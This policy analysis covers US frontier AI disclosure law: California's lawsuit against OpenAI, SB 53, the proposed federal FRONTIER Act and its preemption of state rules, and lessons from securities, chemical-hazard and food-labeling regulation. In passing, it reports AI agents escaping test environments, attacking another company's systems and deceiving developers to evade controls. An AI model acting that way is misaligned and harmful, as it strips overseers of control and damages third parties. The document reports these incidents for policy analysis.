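State investigators seem to have obtained more information than the reporting rules have produced. OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the public learned this only because the state put it in a lawsuit. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 are not all separate confirmed cyberattacks.

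Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued OpenAI on November 16. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

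The complaint's heading cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a claim under it could still rest on a violation of SB 53. Accounts of the case, however, describe misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other people's systems. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Unlike the Unfair Competition Law, SB 53 punishes a breach of internal policy only if the policy is part of the company's frontier AI framework, and it bans misleading statements only if they are about catastrophic risk.

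The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, much less than the $1 million maximum under SB 53. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the fines would total $400,000. A court could count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. Either order could cost the company far more.

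No court has ruled on the claims. Coverage of the suit mentions no earlier penalty under SB 53, which weakly suggests there hasn't been one. New York and Illinois can't have imposed any penalties yet.

The evidence may matter more to the public than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could end the case before that information comes out.

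States without a frontier law are investigating too. Alabama issued a subpoena in August under its deceptive trade practices law (Alabama Attorney General, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026), and 15 states besides California have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. Having several investigators duplicates work, but OpenAI can't end all the questions by satisfying one of them.

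Bonta's suit against OpenAI is evidence against the idea that a state will be lenient with the companies it depends on. AI brought California $366 billion in venture capital this year, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a projected state budget deficit into a surplus. But an attorney general may have different incentives from a legislature, and Bonta sued after an attack that had made headlines around the world.

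### Separating the effect of state law

Zhu did not find that companies announced more of their changes after SB 53 took effect, as they should have if the justification rule worked. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. The share of changed commitments that became weaker fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. With so few revisions, one unusual document could produce either difference. Anthropic's version 3.0 accounts for more than a third of the material changes in the later group.

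Even a large difference would be hard to credit to California, because the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to maintain a safety framework, review it at least once a year and explain how and why each update changed it. They must also send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The companies' documents show the Code's influence. Anthropic's compliance framework and xAI's latest text both refer to "systemic risk", the European term, rather than "catastrophic risk", the term in California's SB 53.

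Companies were also revising their frameworks before either set of rules applied, as their models improved and rivals changed their approaches. Naver, a South Korean company, published a new version in July 2026, although California is not its main market. Some of the weakening and some of the added detail might therefore have happened whatever the law required.

The effect of a disclosure duty would be easier to trace if the duty existed in only one place. The best candidate so far is California's requirement for regular summaries of risk from internal use. The European code also asks developers to describe that use, but in reports on particular models rather than on a schedule. California's summaries are confidential, so only state officials can check whether they have become more informative over the year.

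## What the federal proposals require and which state laws they displace

Until June 2026, the main federal proposals on AI would have limited what states could require without making developers disclose anything about catastrophic risk. Then two House members offered federal duties in exchange for a freeze on state ones. Their draft led to the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would get more information from the very largest developers than any state does. As introduced, it would also stop states from requiring some disclosures that the federal government wouldn't require either.

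### Limits on states without a federal rule

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have kept states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, with an exception for laws that facilitate AI. It would have placed no new duties on developers. California could not have enforced SB 53, then still a bill, until 2035. The moratorium's supporters tried a five-year version before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1.

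President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December. Because an executive order can't repeal a state law, it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut states with "onerous" ones off from part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, but Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled. The government's legal arguments therefore remain untested.

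The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order did not specify what developers would have to report, and Congress probably never gave the FCC power over AI models. Nothing seems to have come of the proposal so far. Broadband Breakfast's late November 2026 list of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws did not include an FCC standard.

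In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the AI law it wanted Congress to pass. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, describes a plan to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and the rules for their own use of AI. The framework opposes a new federal rulemaking body for AI and prefers existing agencies and industry standards. Lennett's account describes no requirement that frontier developers publish a safety framework or report incidents. Congress would have to decide whether SB 53 counts as an undue burden.

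Trump signed another executive order shortly before the House draft came out, setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Officials may learn a lot from developers that take part, but a developer with something to hide can decline.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted last, voting 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Under implied preemption, a federal law overrides a conflicting state law even without a provision that does so explicitly. The FTC's statement would add no disclosure duty, and it seems poorly suited to displacing the frontier laws. Trump's order had asked the agency to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that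 make AI models alter truthful outputs, but the frontier laws don't specify what models should output. A policy statement is also only an agency's reading of the law, which a court can reject.

### The draft with a three-year freeze

The Great American AI Act, the 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026, was the first of these proposals to include public disclosure requirements. Large frontier developers would have had to publish frameworks and transparency reports much like the ones California requires. They would also have had to report incidents within 15 days to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards office. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the draft as requiring reports even when nobody had been hurt, but not when a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls.

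The draft went furthest on audits. Federally licensed private firms, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, would have checked large developers every six months. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company keeps its promises, but the federal verifiers would also have judged whether those promises were good enough.

In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to establish, keep or enforce laws "specifically" regulating the development of AI models. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, meaning Congress would write similar duties into federal law and let state attorneys general enforce them. It would preempt others, including AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is fighting in court. The public would have lost the training-data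 summaries that AB 2013 requires, and the draft's own reporting duties would have covered only frontier developers. States would have kept their laws on the deployment and use of AI.

The line between developing a model and deploying it is hard to draw. A law about how companies offer chatbots to children looks safe from preemption, but if complying means retraining the model, a company could argue that the law regulates development. The 203 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress in June expected the industry to use the clause this way in court. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them.

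The draft's disclosure and verification duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Trahan's office presented the expiry of the freeze as a way to keep Congress engaged. Because both would expire, developers and safety advocates would have had a reason to bargain again: developers would lose their protection from state laws, and advocates would lose the federal audits.

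Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the draft. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the labour federation, quickly objected to its preemption of state laws. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

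### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with Trahan and four other members, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill adapts the frontier rules from the larger draft and changes them substantially. It has no expiry date, so its duties and its limits on states would last until Congress repealed them.

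The U.S. House bill sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The states treat a laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years as a small developer, but the bill would give it most of the heavier duties. A firm that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $800 million on AI in three years is a large developer under the state laws and would not be one under the bill.

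The incident-reporting rule is the bill's biggest improvement on state law. Developers would have 72 hours to report stolen weights or a loss of control, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but hundreds of agents escaping a test environment and attacking another company would surely count. When Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model's escape that week and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill wouldn't fully achieve that, because developers would report in confidence and the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would send Congress and the president only anonymous, aggregated information once a year, starting by January 2028.

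The under secretary would also define which changes to a framework are material enough to need a published justification. Companies now make the first judgement on that, and Zhu's study of their revisions suggests they need a firmer rule. The bill is looser about redactions, letting developers withhold their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase that could cover most of what a reader wants to know about safeguards. The under secretary, unlike state officials today, would get an unredacted copy, but outside experts would not.

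Every large developer would have to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework, and publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Much of the audit clause closely matches the Illinois one, including the developer's right to restrict the auditor's note-taking. The text is unclear about whether the under secretary would see the full audit report, because one clause provides for a redacted copy and another seems to require an unredacted one.

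Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the developers' safeguards were adequate. The reports would cover models that a developer uses only internally, and the developer would have to publish redacted versions. No state requires anything like this. If an official thought a redaction went too far, the under secretary would have 30 days to review it.

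The verifiers would apply a rather generous test, however, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this would allow a model expected to bring $500 billion in benefits to pass even with a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. The verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone was killed or seriously hurt and the plaintiff could show wilful misconduct. This immunity may persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it gives them less reason to be careful.

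The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, but the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, a developer would have at least a year to hire one. If licensing took six months after the rules came out, the first verifiers would begin work about two years after the bill became law. The bill also leaves out the extra money that the June draft would have authorized for CAISI, which now gets $15 million a year. It provides only for fees to cover the cost of registering large developers.

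The table compares the bill with the strictest rule that any of the three states has passed.

| Item | Strictest state rule | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size for heavier duties | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Depends on the company |
| Framework | Ten topics, "in detail" (New York) | Nine topics, plus minimum requirements set by regulation | Federal, if the regulations are demanding |
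| Incident deadline | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 72 hours | Equal |
| Stolen weights or loss of control | Reportable only after death or injury | Reportable without injury | Federal |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, unless the regulator agrees otherwise (New York, Illinois) | The same | Equal |
| Compliance audit | Yearly from 2028, with a redacted report published (Illinois) | Yearly from one year after enactment, with a redacted report published | Nearly equal |
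| Review of whether safeguards are adequate | None | At least every six months, for very large developers | Federal |
| False statements | Any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Knowing ones in transparency reports, and material ones in the reports that very large developers file after a verifier's review | State |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (New York, Illinois) | $1 million per violation for each day it continues | Federal, for lasting violations |
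| Whistleblowers | Protected (California, Illinois) | No provision | State |

The bill omits whistleblower protections, which is odd because the June draft had them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that employees could lose their jobs for using the confidential reporting channel, which is open to the public, and recommends restoring the draft's language. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar complaint. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since the bill limits state rules about what developers disclose and has no clause about employees who speak up.

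State attorneys general could opt in to see the confidential reports and enforce the federal rules, but they would depend on federal officials for both. Under the bill, the under secretary "may" write the regulations for opting in, so an under secretary could try to keep states out by not writing them. A federal lawsuit would also pause any state suit over the same violations, even if the federal suit moved slowly.

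### What states could no longer require

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This is much narrower than the draft's ban on laws about developing models. AB 2013 would probably survive because its training-data summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk. States would also keep general laws that don't single out AI developers, such as the consumer protection law that California is using against OpenAI.

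The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state adds after the bill passes, in which case SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law would all remain in force. It could also mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that the clause is aimed at "closely related" state statutes and names those three, but courts start with the text of a law and may give a summary little weight. Developers and states would probably spend a year or two in court over the word's meaning.

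If the sponsors' reading is right, the ban would cover more companies than the federal duties. The firm with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending must now publish a framework in California. Under the bill it wouldn't have to, since federal law wouldn't require it and California no longer could. The under secretary could raise the size thresholds but not lower them, and each increase would release companies from federal duties without letting states impose their own. The gap is wider for incident reports, because the bill would stop states from requiring them from the developer of any AI model, while only frontier developers would report to the federal government.

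The timing would leave another gap, because the limits on states would apply at once, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and the under secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive reports. Brad Carson's objection about the slow start of private auditing applies to these simpler duties too. If a model's weights were stolen three months after the bill passed, California could no longer require a report, and the federal office might not yet be able to receive one. Congress could easily fix this by keeping state laws in force until the matching federal duties begin.

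### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, 2026, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan announced that she was changing the bill. She promised the full text later, according to the opening of her press release carried by Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast reports that her new summary calls for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people. Unless the bill passes in the few weeks before this Congress ends, Trahan will have to reintroduce it in January.

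Nobody has published a rule for deciding which state laws are "more protective". If the statute doesn't assign that decision to anyone, courts will make it when a developer sues or uses preemption as a defence. That protects states from a hostile administration, but the answer may take years and could differ between courts. Congress could instead let the under secretary decide, which would give companies an answer sooner, though it might change with the next election. Congress could also let a state certify that its own law is more protective and leave a developer to prove otherwise, which would favour the states most.

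Whether the laws are compared as a whole or clause by clause matters as much as who compares them. As a whole, the Illinois law probably protects people less than the FRONTIER Act, which has broader incident reports and the six-monthly verifiers. The Illinois law would then be preempted, and the $600 million firm would not need an audit. If the laws were compared clause by clause, the Illinois audit requirement would still apply to that firm, because federal law would not require it to have an audit. Developers would then have to follow the stricter clause on every point, so they will want the laws compared as a whole, while states will prefer the clause-by-clause comparison.

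More disclosure does not always mean more protection, because a detailed account of a developer's security also helps thieves. A court would need to know what Congress meant to protect before it could decide which law protects it better. The bill could avoid part of this problem by treating a state disclosure law as more protective only if it kept the federal redactions for security.

### Two state duties under each proposal

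Illinois's audit duty and California's internal-use reports show how much depends on the proposal.

| Proposal | Illinois's audit | California's internal-use reports | What developers would owe instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Unenforceable until 2035 | Unenforceable until 2035 | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14365 | Stands unless a court strikes it down | Stand unless a court strikes them down | Nothing so far |
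| White House framework, March 2026 | Falls if Congress finds it an undue burden | Fall if Congress finds them an undue burden | No frontier duty described |
| FTC policy statement | Probably stands | Probably stand | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft | Suspended for three years | Suspended for three years | Six-monthly reviews and confidential reports to CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Falls, on the sponsors' reading | Fall, on the sponsors' reading | Yearly audits, quarterly summaries, and verifiers for very large developers |
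| Trahan's rewrite | Survives where it is more protective | Probably fall if the federal version stays as strict | Not yet published in full |

If the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, became law on March 1, 2027, Illinois's audits would never begin. Federal audits covering much the same ground would start by March 2028, two months after Illinois's were due to start. Illinois would lose little at first, but it could no longer improve the audit later, for example by having auditors check whether a company had reported every incident.

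California's Office of Emergency Services would stop receiving summaries in March, and developers might have nowhere to send them until late August, so about two rounds of quarterly reports could be missed. After that, the federal summaries would be slightly better than California's, because a developer would need the under secretary's agreement to report less often. The state's attorney general could opt in to see them. The public could eventually read redacted reviews of internal use at very large developers, a subject on which it now gets no information from California.

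### The argument between a floor and a ceiling

The law professor William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that a federal floor lets states and courts add protection if the federal rule turns out to be weak, while a ceiling makes one federal institution's choice final. If that institution defers too much to the industry or doesn't update its rule as the risk changes, nobody else can make up for it.

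The invented numbers used earlier show when a floor does better. The best level of disclosure there was 7, and the loss to the country was the square of the distance from it. Let *c* be the level that Congress chooses, below 7, and *s* the level in the strictest state, above 7. A ceiling then costs the country (7 − *c*)² and a floor costs (*s* − 7)², so the floor is better whenever

*s* < 14 − *c*.

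If Congress chose 5, a floor would be better than a ceiling as long as the strictest state stayed below 9. The state with many users and few developers in the earlier example chose 9.3, so the ceiling would be slightly better, with a loss of 4 compared with 5.4 for the floor. If Congress chose only 3, the floor would be much better, with a loss of 5.4 compared with 16 for the ceiling.

Buzbee's worry about outdated rules applies when the risk grows. If more capable models raise the best level from 7 to 9 while Congress stays at 5, the ceiling's loss rises from 4 to 16, and the state at 9.3 is almost exactly right. This case seems more realistic, because frontier AI changes faster than Congress does. But a floor doesn't fix a federal rule that is too strict, and developers still face whatever the strictest state adds.

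The sponsors mainly answer that states would lose the power to write these rules but keep the power to enforce them. With several enforcers behind one standard, Trahan's office says, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". State attorneys general could sue if the federal attorney general won't, at least until a federal suit pauses theirs. But if the standard is weak, all 50 could only enforce it as written. The office compares its approach to the Clean Air Act, but that law lets California seek permission for stricter car emissions standards. Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act as introduced had a similar exception.

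Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the bill imperfect but backs it because he says Congress needs a bill that can pass and get signed. A federal floor, which states could add to, may not become law, since the White House wants a national standard that forbids conflicting state laws and Trump can veto anything else. Schruers, speaking for the industry, says preemption isn't a goal in itself and asks for a "harmonized national approach". A floor would provide that only if states stopped adding to it.

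Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the June draft's preemption outweighed its gains. The sponsors then spent seven weeks narrowing the preemption and sharpening the audit and reporting rules. In a release that Capitol Releases reproduces, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws to fix. The bill as introduced still set a permanent ceiling on state rules, so his praise suggests that someone wary of preemption can accept a good deal of it when the federal duties are strong. His case is good for the information that officials and readers would get about the very largest companies, but weaker for firms that fall between the federal and state size tests and for risks the bill's writers haven't thought of.

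### Accepting federal compliance without preemption

Developers could get much of the benefit of a single rule even if Congress left state law alone, because all three state laws allow the state to accept compliance with a federal standard in place of some or all of the law's own duties. Each state decides whether the federal standard is good enough, which gives Congress a reason to write one that states will accept.

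California's clause covers only incident reports. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would seem to qualify easily, since it has a shorter deadline and doesn't require an injury. Once the Office of Emergency Services approved it, a developer could choose to report to the federal government alone. If a later administration weakened the rule, California could presumably withdraw its approval, an option it would not have under a federal ceiling.

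Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole act if the federal rule required comparable audits. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits would probably qualify, although they would check a company only against its own framework, while Illinois's auditors also check compliance with the law. A developer covered by both could then deal with one auditor and file one set of reports.

These clauses wouldn't give the industry everything it wants from preemption. California would still require frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, though a developer could post one framework that satisfied both governments. A state could refuse to accept the federal standard, or accept it and then pass a new law. A firm that earns $600 million a year but spends too little to fall under the federal tier would still have to publish its framework in California.

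## What happened to disclosure when other fields got federal rules

Congress has had to decide before whether states may require more disclosure than federal law does. It allowed them to for securities in the 1930s and for public reporting of chemicals in 1986, but not for food labels in 2016. It has never passed a general law on stolen personal data. A federal agency wrote a rule on climate risk disclosure and later abandoned it.

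### Securities

Kansas passed the first broad state securities law in 1911. People called such laws "blue sky" laws, after promoters who supposedly sold shares in nothing but the sky. A company had to file information with the state's bank commissioner, who could approve a sale only if he judged that the security promised "a fair return". Twenty-four more states had such laws by the end of 1913, and every state except Nevada did by the early 1930s. Mahoney and Mei (2025) point out in *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation* that companies disclosed to the official, not to investors. Frontier developers now similarly send their summaries of internal use to a state office.

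State securities laws were also weak on sales across state lines. If a New York broker wrote to a customer in Kansas and she mailed back an order, most lawyers thought the contract arose in New York, so only New York's law applied, and it didn't require advance approval. A company that could interest New York brokers in its securities could therefore sell to Kansans without Kansas's approval. The frontier AI laws avoid this gap for released models.

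Small companies could not avoid the law this way. In the law's first two years, 111 companies applied to sell securities in Kansas, and the commissioner approved 49. Mahoney and Mei compared Kansas with a weighted mix of states that had no such law yet, and estimate that by 1914 its manufacturing capital per person was 16% lower than it would have been without the law. Businesses also failed more often in states that adopted these laws. Agrawal (2013), in *The impact of investor protection law on corporate policy and performance*, found instead that companies under these laws paid higher dividends, issued more shares and grew. However, the companies he studied already had publicly traded shares, and Mahoney and Mei suspect that officials readily approved such companies and turned away small newcomers.

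This is stronger evidence against letting officials decide what may be sold than against disclosure. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a ban on unsafe releases that was closer to the Kansas approach, but the state later dropped it.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether companies left strict states. Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, write that a firm could easily move its legal presence to a friendlier state and that states competed for tax revenue and jobs. Mahoney and Mei looked for a shift of business establishments toward states without blue sky laws and found none. Both can be right, because moving a company's legal home is much easier than moving its factory.

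After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required public disclosure. The Securities Act of 1933 covered companies selling new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required regular reports from companies listed on exchanges and created the SEC. The 1933 Act set a federal minimum, since it preserved the states' power to regulate offerings (SEC, 1997). In 1996, more than sixty years later, Congress stopped states from registering and reviewing "covered securities", which include those listed on the main national exchanges.

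Economists have argued for sixty years about whether the federal acts helped. Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared large new issues of industrial shares before and after the 1933 Act. He divided each share's later price by the market's overall movement, so a value of 100 means the share kept pace with the market.

| | Issued 1923–28 | Issued 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|
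| Average after one year | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| Average after five years | 58.5 | 69.6 |
| Spread after one year (standard deviation) | 43.7 | 23.9 |
| Issues by companies less than three years old, in a smaller sample | 38 of 53 | 6 of 26 |

In both periods, buyers of new shares lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. The later issues did significantly better after three and four years, but not after five. Stigler concluded that investors had gained little. The spread of outcomes had nearly halved, which puzzled him. His best explanation was that the SEC had kept new companies out of the market.

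Fox thinks average returns can't show whether disclosure worked. Investors pay less for new shares if they know less about them than about old ones, so they should earn a normal return both before and after the federal rules. He instead treats the narrower spread of returns as evidence that disclosure worked, because better information brings share prices closer to what the shares turn out to be worth. Romano answers that the spread narrowed because risky issues had disappeared. Stigler's count of young companies supports her, but better information could also have narrowed the spread, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

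The period before the 1933 Act may also be a poor baseline. A working paper from the FTC argues that other rules already required most of the Act's disclosures in the 1920s, so Stigler may have compared two disclosure regimes. A critique of Stigler in ProMarket argues that neither state laws nor the exchanges had ever secured adequate disclosure.

In 1973 George Benston tested the 1934 Act with a better design. He compared 466 companies on the New York Stock Exchange, some of which already published their sales figures. If mandatory disclosure was valuable, the companies that didn't publish them should have gained more from it. Between February 1934 and June 1935, their shares beat the expected return by 0.72%, compared with 0.10% for the companies that did, and neither figure was distinguishable from chance. Fox replies that the test was far too weak. If the sales requirement had made the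 affected companies half a percent more valuable, a gain worth about $19 billion in the market of 2001, Benston's method would have had a 1 in 25 chance of detecting it.

Binz and Graham reduced the noise by looking only at the three days around each earnings announcement. After the Act, share prices of companies that had withheld sales figures reacted about 42% more strongly to the same amount of earnings news. The reaction didn't change for companies that had published them all along. Investors evidently found the first group's reports more informative than before. Zhao, Li and Xu, in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, similarly found that volatility fell more for companies that had disclosed poorly before 1934.

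Enforcement seems to have mattered at least as much as the new information companies disclosed. The share of companies withholding sales figures fell gradually, from 40% in 1934 to 6% in 1938, but Binz and Graham find that investors' reactions changed at once, in 1935. Reactions changed more in industries and states where the SEC brought more cases. In its first four years, the agency won permanent injunctions against 657 firms and individuals.

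A common regulator also made companies easier to compare. *Financial Reporting Effects of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act* reports that similar firms' accounts became more alike, and that investors learned more about an industry from its leading companies' earnings. It attributes these changes to the SEC's reporting instructions and its practice of reviewing filings and sending comments back. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary could also prescribe formats, but the bill doesn't require a reply to filings.

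These studies disagree largely because they measure different things. Average returns barely moved, prices became steadier and earnings reports became more informative, and all three findings could be true. None of the studies measured whether the benefits exceeded the costs. According to Binz and Graham's review, a later extension of the rules to small companies drove many of them off the market where their shares traded, but the shares of those that stayed rose in price and became easier to trade.

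The evidence on frontier AI disclosure will never be this good. Benston studied 466 companies and still couldn't detect a half-percent effect, and perhaps ten developers fall under the frontier laws. Investors also trade on company reports, so a researcher can see from prices within three days whether investors learned anything from a report, but no price tracks the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon.

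### Chemical hazards

Workers and their neighbours got separate federal rules about dangerous chemicals, three years apart, and the two treated state law very differently.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began work on a disclosure rule in 1977. The Carter administration proposed one in January 1981, and the Reagan administration withdrew it weeks later. States and cities then passed "right-to-know" laws, and chemical manufacturers, who had resisted a federal rule, began to ask for one.

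OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1983) required chemical makers and importers to assess the hazards of their products, and required manufacturers to inform their workers through labels, data sheets and training. OSHA (2011) later wrote that before the rule, many employers and workers had known "little or nothing" about the dangers. The rule covered workers in states that had no such law, but it also displaced some stricter state requirements, such as parts of New Jersey's law.

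How much state law the federal standard displaced depended on the state. About half the states run their own workplace safety programmes with federal approval, and their rules must be at least as effective as OSHA's, so for them the standard was closer to a floor. Elsewhere it worked as a ceiling, and courts had to decide which state rules it overrode. Environmental Law Reporter's *New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (1985) summarizes a federal appeals ruling that the standard overrode New Jersey's rules on workplace hazards in manufacturing. New Jersey could still regulate other employers and make manufacturers disclose environmental hazards. The same court struck down part of Pennsylvania's law the next year, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Manufacturers Ass'n of Tri-County v. Knepper* (1986). In 1989 it let most of New Jersey's container labels stand, as Environmental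 Law Reporter's *New Jersey Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (1989) reports.

Litigation over which state duties had survived lasted six years. Litigation over the FRONTIER Act's bar on "new substantive obligations" could easily take as long.

The federal rule improved, partly because unions and several states sued OSHA, arguing that the rule covered only manufacturing and protected trade secrets too generously. An appeals court largely agreed in 1985, and in 1987 OSHA extended the rule to other industries. This raised the minimum protection for workers in states without their own laws, but it also meant that OSHA's rule overrode state laws in more industries.

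The information was often poor. In 1995 Paul Kolp and two colleagues published a check of 150 data sheets supplied by chemical makers. They found that 37% described health effects accurately, and only 11% were accurate on all four of health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits. In *Worker "Right to Know" in 30-Year Retrospect* (2007), one of the rule's negotiators called the result "a mixture of success, frustration and unmet expectations". Bommasani and colleagues think disclosure in consumer products and energy worked best when someone independently verified the industry's safety claims.

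In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and eight months later a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred to hospital. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act to inform people living near industrial plants. It required large manufacturing plants to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish the figures in what became the Toxics Release Inventory. The act expressly left state and local laws in force.

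The first figures, in 1989, surprised investors as well as neighbours. James Hamilton (1995) estimated that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. Disclosure doesn't explain the whole decline, because other pollution rules tightened in those years. Plants also estimated their own releases, so reported releases may have fallen more than actual ones.

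Some states required more than the act did. Massachusetts passed a law in 1989 that made plants report the toxic chemicals they used, not only those they released, and plan how to use less. New Jersey also collected data on use. Lori Bennear (2007) compared plants in states that required such planning with plants elsewhere and found that releases fell more in the states that required it. She had a common measure because plants in every state reported to the federal inventory in the same format. A federal floor for frontier AI disclosure could provide a similar measure for state experiments, which are otherwise very hard to evaluate.

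Anyone can rank 20,000 plants by pounds of benzene, but no one can rank even ten AI developers by their frameworks, because each company sets its own danger thresholds. People also know which plant is near their home. The people a frontier model might harm could be anywhere, so the useful readers of developers' disclosures are mostly researchers, journalists and officials who read on their behalf.

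### Genetically modified food

Vermont, with about one five-hundredth of the American population, briefly set the labeling rule for much of the country's packaged food in 2016. Its 2014 law required makers of genetically modified food to label it as such from July 1, 2016. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws earlier, but those would take effect only once enough other states did the same, which never happened.

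In the months before Vermont's deadline for labeling genetically engineered food, Campbell Soup, General Mills, Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra announced that they would label packages nationwide, because separate packaging for Vermont would have cost too much. This is the California effect at its strongest, even though Vermont lacks the large market that Bradford considers necessary, presumably because printing a few more words on every package was so cheap.

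The industry had meanwhile been asking Congress for a law limiting what states could require, and got one on July 29, 2016. The Department of Agriculture had two years to write the federal rule, and companies didn't have to comply until January 2022. For more than five years, federal law barred states from requiring a label but didn't yet require one itself. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has a similar gap, although it should last only about a year.

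The federal label was also weaker than Vermont's. Vermont had counted a food as genetically engineered if modified ingredients made up more than 0.9% of its weight. The department allowed up to 5% of an ingredient to be modified if this was unintentional, and exempted refined foods such as sugar and oil if they contained no detectable modified genetic material. The statute also let companies replace words with a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Congress suspected that the codes might not work, so it told the department to study them and add another option if shoppers lacked access. The study found that most shoppers had technical trouble with the codes, and the department then gave companies the option of a text message service.

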